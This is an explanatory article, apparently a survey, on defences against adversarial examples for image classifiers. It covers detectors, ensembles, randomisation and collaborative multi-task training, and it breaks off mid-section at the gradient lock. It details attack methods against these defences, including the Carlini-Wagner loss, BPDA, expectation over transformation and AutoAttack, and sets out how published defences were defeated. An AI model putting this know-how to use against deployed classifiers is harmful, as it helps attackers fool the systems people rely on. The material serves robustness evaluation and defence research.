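# Defences against adversarial examples that enlarge the attacker's search space

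## What does it mean to enlarge an attacker's search space?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for photographs. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat usually doesn't notice the change and still recognises the cat. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs by numerical optimisation, according to a survey of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

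Some defences try to make adversarial examples harder to find, whereas many others try to rid the classifier of them. They do this by adding outputs or models that the attacker must also fool, randomising the classifier, hiding a key, or making the answers the attacker gets less useful. Xiao and Zheng (2019) reason in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* that if adversarial examples are an inherent feature of high-dimensional data, as some results suggest, a defender might settle for concealing them.

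An attacker changes an image by adding a perturbation δ, and a norm measures the size of that change. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, is a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The image is therefore a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, and δ is a list of 3,072 changes. The L0 norm counts the changed values (some papers count pixels), the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. Changing 100 values by 8 each gives an L0 of 100, an L2 of 80 and an L-infinity of 8. Changing one value by 80 gives the same L2, but an L0 of 1 and an L-infinity of 80.

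The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker can change every value at once by up to 8 steps, so the first perturbation above is within the budget and the second is not. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the budgets as a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails against an attacker limited in this way will almost certainly fail against one with fewer limits.

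Even this budget leaves 17 options for most values, from −8 to +8, which gives about 10^3,780 candidate perturbations for one small picture. Nobody can try them all, so every attack is a search procedure. What it can do depends on what the attacker knows.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls somewhere between, but papers define the term differently. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), grey-box attackers may know the architecture but not the parameters. In *Keep It Real* (2025), they know the defence and can run inputs through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an attacker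 who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the defence, whom *Keep It Real* would call black-box. A success rate "against grey-box attacks" therefore means little without the paper's definition of the term.

### Three ways to search

The most direct method follows gradients. The model computes logits, one score per class, and a loss function turns them into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction of change that makes the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction:

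x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips the image to keep it within the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, with an objective based on the logits. All of these methods need white-box access to some model.

That model need not be the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it and sends them to the target. Many of them fail there. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The plain iterated gradient-sign attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, on 7.5%. GRA, a variant designed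 to transfer better, raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%.

A query attack works directly on the target model, using its answers to guide changes to the image. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly nudging the image in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and comparing the scores. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already gets wrong and move along the boundary between classes towards the original image. According to NIST, recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries.

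### The task in four cases

Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Against one fixed classifier the attacker must

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still state the task this way. A targeted attack has the stricter goal of producing one particular wrong label. Gradient methods suit the problem because the attacker can maximise the loss instead of searching directly for a wrong label, and the only remaining constraint is the budget, which clipping enforces.

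A detector g breaks that arrangement. Suppose that g rejects an input when its score is positive. The attacker now needs two things of the same δ:

f(x + δ) ≠ y and g(x + δ) < 0.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why it is awkward to fool a classifier and a detector together. The attacker can optimise for one condition, but the other remains a constraint that clipping cannot enforce. The usual workaround is to optimise a weighted sum of the two goals. If the weight is badly chosen, the search keeps pushing the detector's score far below zero while the classifier still gives the right answer. Their own attack works on one goal at each step, chosen according to whether the classifier is already fooled, and avoids moves that undo progress on the other. It reduced the accuracy of four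 published detection defences to 0%, with none of the inputs detected. For those four, the second condition had hindered the usual search, but there were still enough inputs that met both conditions for an attacker to find. A detector does not have to be a separate model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, proposed collaborative multi-task training, in which the classifier has a second output and the system accepts an input only if the two outputs form a pair listed in a table.

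In an ensemble, the defender combines the outputs of several models, and the number of members an attacker must fool depends on the combining rule. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) defines three rules. Under unanimity, all n members must give the same wrong label. Under majority, at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members must, which is three out of five, and the system rejects inputs on which no label reaches that number. Under averaging, the system combines the members' scores and picks the label with the highest total. In notation from *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), let S be the set of perturbations within the budget and Sᵢ the part of S that fools member i. Under unanimity, every successful perturbation lies in the overlap S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, which cannot be larger than the smallest Sᵢ. How much smaller it is depends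 on the members, and if they are identical, the ensemble gives no benefit because the overlap is the same as each Sᵢ.

Averaging offers no such guarantee. Suppose an ensemble has three members and must choose between two classes. Two members score the correct class 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49, but the attacker has pushed the third member's scores to 0.01 and 0.99. The totals are 1.03 for the correct class and 1.97 for the wrong one, so the attacker only needed to fool one member.

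The last case is a randomised classifier, f(x; r), which draws a fresh random value r for each input. A perturbation may now work on one draw and fail on the next, so, as Sharad and colleagues point out, it no longer makes sense to speak of a fixed set of adversarial examples. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the chance of an error,

Pr over r of [f(x + δ; r) ≠ y],

which is how *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) sets up the problem. A dependable attack needs a δ that succeeds on most draws. An attacker who can retry freely needs much less. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, note that if the classifier is right with probability p on each draw, it is right N times running with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, twenty submissions of the same image give the attacker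 an 88% chance of at least one error.

### What grows and what does not

In all four cases S is the same set of 10^3,780 perturbations that the budget allows, and the defence adds none. When Sharad and colleagues write that randomness enlarges the adversary's search space, they are describing a longer list of conditions that a candidate must meet, here one for each likely draw. Extra conditions usually mean that fewer perturbations succeed. Uncertainty means that the attacker must do more work to judge each one, for instance thirty gradient computations per step instead of one. One effect can occur without the other, since successful perturbations may be rare and still easy to reach if the gradient leads straight to them.

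Adversarial training has a different aim. The defender trains the model on adversarial examples made against it as training goes on, which amounts to solving

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum adjusts the model until even the worst perturbation found does little damage. If that worked perfectly, the set of successful perturbations would be empty. In practice it shrinks. Jung and Szyller trained a CIFAR-10 model this way, with 1% of the training labels deliberately altered for their audit, and a targeted attack at 8/255 still succeeded on 36.8% of the images the model had classified correctly. NIST counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have proved resilient, at the price of expensive training and usually lower accuracy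 on clean images.

Feature squeezing shrinks the attacker's search space instead of enlarging it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) starts from the observation that input spaces are often larger than necessary, which gives attackers more ways to alter an input. One remedy is to round the pixels of a greyscale image from 256 levels to two. If the attacker moves a pixel from 200 to 208, it becomes white either way and the change disappears. Moving a pixel from 125 to 133 still has an effect because it crosses the threshold, so the attacker has fewer useful changes left, though not none. The method can also detect adversarial examples by comparing the model's outputs on the original and squeezed images. The attacker then has to meet a second condition, which is to keep those outputs similar while still fooling the model.

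### "None exists" and "hard to find"

A single counterexample can disprove the claim that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given image. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that none exists. A claim that adversarial examples are hard to find is relative to a particular attack and amount of effort, so a better search can disprove it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned the difference into a quantity. A model's true adversarial risk is its average loss when every image gets the worst perturbation within the budget. A test measures only the loss that one particular attack achieves. They call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack:

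obscurity = true risk − measured risk.

The true risk usually can't be computed, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. A defence that used a denoising network on ImageNet photographs kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but 0% against stronger attacks, so all of its apparent robustness was obscurity. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model stayed at about its original 47% under stronger attacks.

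Such a gap usually comes from gradient masking, in which the model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that telling a real gain in robustness from added difficulty in finding adversarial examples is not trivial. It describes one strong warning sign, which is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so that result points to a fault in the white-box search.

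When a defence is meant to make searching harder, the failure of a standard attack is weak evidence that it works, because the attack's settings may simply not suit the defence. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, designed specifically against a defence by someone who knows how it works. Estimates of what such an attacker could compute have also been poor. The researchers who proposed a random-resizing defence called it "computationally impossible" to attack over many more of the random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports getting past the defence by optimising over the distribution of resizings.

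### Why these defences suit a service that answers only queries

A white-box attacker can include the detector in the objective, compute gradients for every ensemble member and average over the random draws. Each step takes computing time but presents few other obstacles. But when a company runs its classifier on its own servers and returns only predictions, as cloud providers do, the attacker has to learn everything from those predictions, which the company controls. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, therefore groups hard-to-reverse-engineer ensembles, restricted access and randomised outputs together as defences against attackers who probe by query.

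Noise can seriously hinder such an attacker. In many query attacks, the attacker makes a small change, queries the target to see whether it helped, and keeps or discards it. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how noise can flip the sign of the difference between two outputs, so that the attacker keeps a bad change or discards a good one and the search drifts.

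This setting still leaves room for transfer attacks, which can work without the target's outputs until the final submission. *Wild Patterns* notes that attackers have easily bypassed masked gradients by using substitute models. The defender also can't count on keeping the method secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Random values drawn anew for each input can qualify, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

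## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack search, and what do stronger attacks add?

If a defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find, a weak search may miss them and make the defence look more robust than it is. For years, the Carlini-Wagner attack was a common choice for testing defences. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) proposed three white-box attacks, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, and hoped that others would adopt them as a benchmark. "The Carlini-Wagner attack" usually means the L2 version.

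### The search, step by step

The attacker starts with an image x and a target class t. Projected gradient descent fixes a budget and looks for the worst error inside it. Carlini-Wagner has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label. Gradient methods can't handle "the label must be t" directly, because a label jumps from one class to another instead of changing smoothly. The attack replaces that condition with a penalty:

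minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ),

where ℓ(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ over i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z stands for the logits. The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. If the target class has logit 2 and the highest other logit is 7, the loss is 5. The constant c weights the loss against the size of the perturbation, and κ sets how far below zero the loss may fall.

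The attack works much better with logits than with probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With random target classes, the logit version above succeeded on every image, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded on 44%. A confident model's probabilities barely change near the original image, then change very fast near the boundary between classes. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the starting image. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

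Every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, so the attack uses a change of variable:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

The attacker searches over w, which can be any number. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives about 0.98.

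The attacker must still choose c. If it is too small, the size term dominates and the image hardly changes. If it is too large, the search moves quickly to the target class but ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. The attack therefore tries 20 values of c by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. Each value gets 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, so one image can take 200,000 steps. The attacker then rounds the result to whole pixel values. Because the perturbation is so small, rounding can undo it, in which case a further search adjusts single pixel values until the attack works again.

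The Carlini-Wagner attack made undefended networks output the target class on 100% of images. For random targets, the mean L2 size of the perturbation was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.33 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### What κ changes

The floor at −κ determines when the search stops pushing. Here is the example from above, continued with invented logits:

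| Target's logit | Best other logit | Loss with κ = 0 | Loss with κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | −11 |
| 43 | 3 | 0 | −40 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | −40 |

With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum once the target logit equals the other logit. After that, only the size term affects the search, so the search shrinks the perturbation until the input is at the decision boundary. With κ = 40, the loss keeps falling until the target logit leads by 40. The gap between the two logits has to change by 45 instead of 5, which takes a larger perturbation.

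The extra size helps when the attacker can't access the target model. Two models trained for the same task tend to have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so an image that barely crosses the first model's boundary may still lie on the correct side of the second's. An image far inside the wrong region is more likely to fool both. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST models, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

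κ counts in units of logits, and models differ in the scale of theirs. A lead of 40 is enormous for a network with logits around 5 and small for one with logits in the hundreds, so the same κ in two papers need not mean the same confidence.

### How it broke distillation and MagNet

Defensive distillation was the first prominent defence to be broken. The defender trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size. The defender divides the logits by a "temperature" T while training both networks, and resets T to 1 at test time. Its proposers reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

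In practice, defensive distillation inflated the logits, raising their average size from 5.8 to 482 at temperature T = 100. With logits that large, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so an attack based on probabilities cannot use it to choose which pixels to change. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first broke the defence by scaling the logits back down and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

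Their own L2 attack uses logits, so it needed no such repair, and it succeeded on 100% of images from distilled networks. The mean perturbation for random targets grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbation nearly doubled, but it still amounts to fewer than three steps out of 255 per value. Raising the temperature had sharply reduced the success of older attacks, but temperature had no visible relation to the distance of the nearest adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). Examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one almost every time once κ reached 40, twice the value that sufficed between ordinary networks.

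MagNet was closer to the defences that deliberately enlarge the search. It relies on auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Detectors reject an image if the auto-encoder reproduces it badly, and a "reformer" passes the remaining images through an auto-encoder to remove small perturbations. *MagNet* (2017) stresses that the detectors never see adversarial examples in training, so they don't depend on one kind of attack. The defender also trains several reformers and picks one at random. The paper claims to defend against a grey-box attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and that MagNet is in place, but doesn't know the auto-encoders' parameters.

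That attacker can train auto-encoders too. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 of their own, summed the classifier's loss over all of them, and added a penalty for triggering any detector. To leave a margin for error, they made their detectors stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%. They did not tune the settings, but a κ of only 1 was enough to fool the real system on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean perturbation size was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the undefended classifiers.

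Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection because anyone could repeat the training procedure that produced them. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise researchers who make grey-box claims to attack a copy of the whole defence, which is a stronger test than transferring adversarial examples from an undefended model.

### When the gradient is no guide

Distillation is a clear example of gradient masking, because adversarial examples still existed at much the same distance but the usual gradient no longer led to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by the design of the defence itself, and identifies three causes. A step such as rounding may have no useful derivative. Random choices at test time may make each gradient differ from the last. A long series of computations may make the gradient shrink to nothing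 or explode as it passes back through them.

Masking is likely if one large step works better than many small ones, or if random guessing finds examples that a gradient attack missed. Another check is to remove the budget. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn the image into a plain grey square, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested image classifiers for ballots and found that one iterative attack still left a ResNet-20 network with 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. The network can't have been robust to unlimited changes, so the attack was failing. Every iterative attack that used the standard cross-entropy loss on this network had the same problem.

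**Backward pass differentiable approximation** deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds each greyscale pixel to black or white. Raising a pixel from 120 to 121 leaves it black, so the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore runs the real defence in the forward direction, rounding included, and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. If the defence g returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is "no change at all", which gives

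gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

This shows which way the rounded pixel should move to help the attack. The attacker nudges the original pixel in that direction. The rounded value stays the same for a few steps, then flips when the original pixel crosses the threshold. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack needs more steps than usual. If the attacker also uses the stand-in on the forward pass, the attack works much worse, or not at all, because it is then optimised against a different defence.

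**Expectation over transformation** deals with randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for a different purpose, to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint. The attacker maximises the average loss over the random draws t,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y).

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw a few values of t at each step, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off some of the network's internal units. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, though they require about ten times as much computation as a single draw.

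### The 2018 study

*Obfuscated Gradients* applied these tools to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness, and none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Main obstacle for the attacker | Dataset | Accuracy left |
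|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful derivative | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | No useful derivative, some randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Listed with the derivative problems | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
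| Defense-GAN | Very long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the last column doesn't rank the defences. Cascade adversarial training faced half the budget of plain adversarial training and still did worse. Its original evaluation was sound, though, and reported only 16%.

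Thermometer encoding shows that a defence can make a model less robust. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and no gradient passes through that step. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the defenders had trained against an attack that their encoding had weakened.

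The random-resizing defence had kept 32.8% accuracy in its proposers' strongest test, which optimised against a small fixed set of random patterns. The resulting examples fitted those patterns and failed on others. Drawing new patterns at each step brought accuracy to 0%, even when the attackers counted an image as a success only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. Defeating the local intrinsic dimensionality detector required neither tool. It missed high-confidence examples, which a large κ produces, even when the attacker had made them without knowing about the detector.

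Defense-GAN partly withstood the attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time. The defence replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The study found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, and a perfect version of the defence would leave those unchanged. The real version is imperfect and alters them, which makes the attack harder. This protection comes from a flaw in the defence, and a better attack might remove it.

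The study also argues that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attacks succeed equally often. This bears on every defence that enlarges the attacker's search space. The argument is hard to dispute for a white-box attacker, but less convincing for one who has to estimate gradients from queries, each of which may cost money or attract attention.

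Masking still occurs in newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a case in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works in many small denoising steps. Attack code had computed the wrong gradients through those steps, and later work corrected it. The review finds no single procedure that covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system.

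### What AutoAttack adds

All these repairs take skill and time, and a defender who is testing their own defence has little incentive to look for them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that works without tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

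- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, which starts large and halves whenever progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

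The new loss fixes a weakness that the Carlini-Wagner loss shares with cross-entropy to a lesser degree. Take a model with three classes and logits 7, 2 and 1, where the first class is correct. The correct class has a probability of about 0.99, so cross-entropy still has a small gradient. Multiply all logits by 100 and the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient vanishes. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss, the best wrong logit minus the correct one, goes from −5 to −500. It keeps its gradient, but its scale has changed a hundredfold, and *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that this can still cause severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits. The new loss divides by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

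−(7 − 2) / (7 − 1) ≈ −0.83,

and it stays at −0.83 after the multiplication. In Croce and Hein's comparison over 43 models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was nearly as good on average. On individual models, however, it left up to 21 points more accuracy standing, and it was never better by more than 5.

Running several different attacks matters as much as the choice of loss. One CIFAR-10 model, reported to have 31.4% robust accuracy, kept 89.5% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against Auto-PGD with the new loss. On another model, FAB did not lower accuracy and both versions of Auto-PGD left it above 30%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so cannot be misled by them, lowered it to 20.4%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%, compared with a reported 52.4%.

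Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from the 2018 study was only 3 points below its original figure. For randomized classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that they stop working under a slightly different draw. All nine of those results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

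AutoAttack is still a common benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack isn't adapted to the particular defence being tested. It has no loss term for a detector, and it cannot train a copy of hidden components the way the attack on MagNet did. Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a "best known" accuracy beside each defence's AutoAttack figure, which allows for results from stronger attacks.

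### Two attacks called CW

In a results table, "CW" can mean the original attack, which has no budget and minimises the L2 size of the perturbation. It can also mean projected gradient descent on the original attack's loss, with a fixed budget, usually in L-infinity. This second version doesn't search over c, use tanh or minimise the perturbation.

The second use goes back at least to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the source of the adversarially trained model above. Its "CW" row gives 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, close to the 45.8% for projected gradient descent with cross-entropy. "CW" was much weaker than ordinary projected gradient descent when transferred from a separately trained copy, leaving 78.7% accuracy rather than 64.2%. Some papers use clearer names. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial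 Defenses* (2022) calls the hybrid PGDCW, and *DIGN* (2026), which proposes a noise-based defence, labels a column "CW-PGD100".

Other papers use "CW" to mean the original attack. *Ignition Phase* (2025) lists it as the L2 attack beside AutoAttack at 8/255 in L-infinity, so the two columns measure different things. It also reports a single c of 1 and 100 steps, whereas the 2016 version used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs the attack without a budget and reports the mean L2 size of the perturbations it found, which is the natural measure for this attack. Accuracy is a less natural measure because the original attack doesn't limit perturbation size and should always succeed eventually. Any accuracy above zero therefore reflects either a size limit added afterwards or a search that stopped before succeeding.

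### What surviving Carlini-Wagner shows today

The original Carlini-Wagner attack is no longer the best search available, so surviving it is weaker evidence for a defence than it once was. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. Carlini-Wagner did not make the top five for L2 on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and its L-infinity version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. It was designed for many more steps and might have ranked higher with all of them, but many papers also run it with fewer. The comparison also found that one attack could score 91% of the best achievable result in one software library and 26% in another, so an attack's name and step count don't fully describe a test.

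The Carlini-Wagner attack can fail to distinguish adversarially trained models from undefended ones. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tested Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, an alternative to standard neural networks, on CIFAR-10. Under projected gradient descent, adversarial training was clearly ahead, and the best adversarially trained model kept about 54.6% accuracy. Under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, the best model kept 31.2%, and several undefended models did about as well.

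Defences that enlarge the search space are especially likely to withstand the Carlini-Wagner attack without being robust. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the boundary, just as FAB does, so a little noise in the classifier can make its examples fail without making the model more robust. The standard loss doesn't include a second output or a detector. If part of the system is hidden, examples made on an undefended substitute may fail where examples made on a copy of the defence would succeed. Collaborative multi-task training was tested against Carlini-Wagner, and the results depend heavily on which κ was used and on whether the attacker's loss covered both outputs.

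## How does collaborative multi-task training make the search harder?

Collaborative multi-task training accepts an answer only if the classifier's two outputs form a listed pair, so an attacker has to produce both a wrong label and the second label paired with it. Wang and colleagues first described the method in 2018, and an IEEE journal accepted a revised version in July 2020. In the revision, they redesigned one main component and replaced most of their figures for transferred attacks.

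The method includes ordinary adversarial training, which should stop perturbations that barely cross a decision boundary. The comparison of outputs should catch perturbations that go well past the boundary. A further component, the gradient lock, should stop an attacker who knows about the comparison and targets both outputs at once.

### Pairing the labels

The defender starts with a trained classifier F and attacks its training images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), without choosing a target class. For each class i, the defender then averages the classifier's output over the Nᵢ adversarial images that started in that class:

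pᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · Σ F(x_adv).

This gives one average probability per class, and the class with the lowest average becomes the partner of class i. Here is an invented example with four classes:

| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "ship" | "truck" | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 | ship |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | truck |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.50 | dog |
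| Truck | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.40 | cat |

Wang and colleagues call the partner the "robust label" because pushing an image of class i into that class should take the most effort. With ten classes, two outputs can form 100 pairs of labels, of which the table allows ten.

According to the paper on collaborative multi-task training, the defender doesn't need to know which attack is coming, because low-confidence examples from five different attacks produced similar patterns of confusion on CIFAR-10. High-confidence examples produced a different pattern, which the paper gives as the reason the comparison catches them.

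The rule picks each class's partner separately, so two classes can end up with the same one. This is most likely for classes that resemble each other, since the class that cats are least often mistaken for may well be the same for dogs. If both had "ship" as their partner, an attacker could turn a cat into a dog without changing the second output, so the table would not make attacks between those two classes any harder.

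### Training the two outputs

The second output, or paired output, is an extra layer of logits on top of the network's last hidden layer. It shares everything below that layer with the main output. The defender trains both together by minimising

0.4 · J(x, y) + 0.4 · J(x_adv, y) + 0.2 · ½ [ J(x, y′) − J(x_adv, y′) ],

where J is the cross-entropy loss, y the correct label, y′ its partner, and x_adv an adversarial version of x from the current training step. The two terms weighted 0.4 train the main output to give the correct label on clean and adversarial images alike. The minus sign in the last term lowers the loss when the paired output gets an adversarial image wrong.

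Suppose the main output gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph of a cat and 0.6 on the adversarial version, while the paired output gives "ship" 0.8 and 0.3. The loss is then

0.4 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.1 × (0.22 − 1.20) ≈ 0.15.

If the paired output had stayed at 0.8 on the adversarial version, the loss would have been 0.25. Training therefore makes the main output stable under small perturbations and the paired output sensitive to them.

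In use, the system looks up the two labels in the table. The clean photograph gives "cat" and "ship", which match, so the system answers "cat". An attacker who doesn't know about the paired output pushes the main label to "dog". The table pairs "dog" with "truck", but nothing in the attack steers the paired output to "truck". If that output stays at "ship" or changes to "cat", the system rejects the image. The system also rejects an image if the attack fails to change the main label but changes the paired one, even though the system's answer would have been right.

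### The gradient lock

An attacker who knows about the table can aim for "dog" and "truck" together by minimising a weighted sum,

η · L₁(Z(x), t) + (1 − η) · L₂(Z′(x), t′),

where Z and Z′ are the logits of the main and paired outputs, t is the target class and t′ its partner. Wang and colleagues concede that this simple sum is enough to defeat the comparison. They consider it a very strong assumption that the attacker knows the partners, since they picture someone feeding large numbers of adversarial examples through the model to find them. But anyone who can run both outputs can read the partners off clean images. On MNIST, ten would usually do, one for each digit.

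The gradient lock is their answer. It adds the two sets of logits and multiplies the sum by a random mask:

Z* = α ⊙ (Z + Z′).

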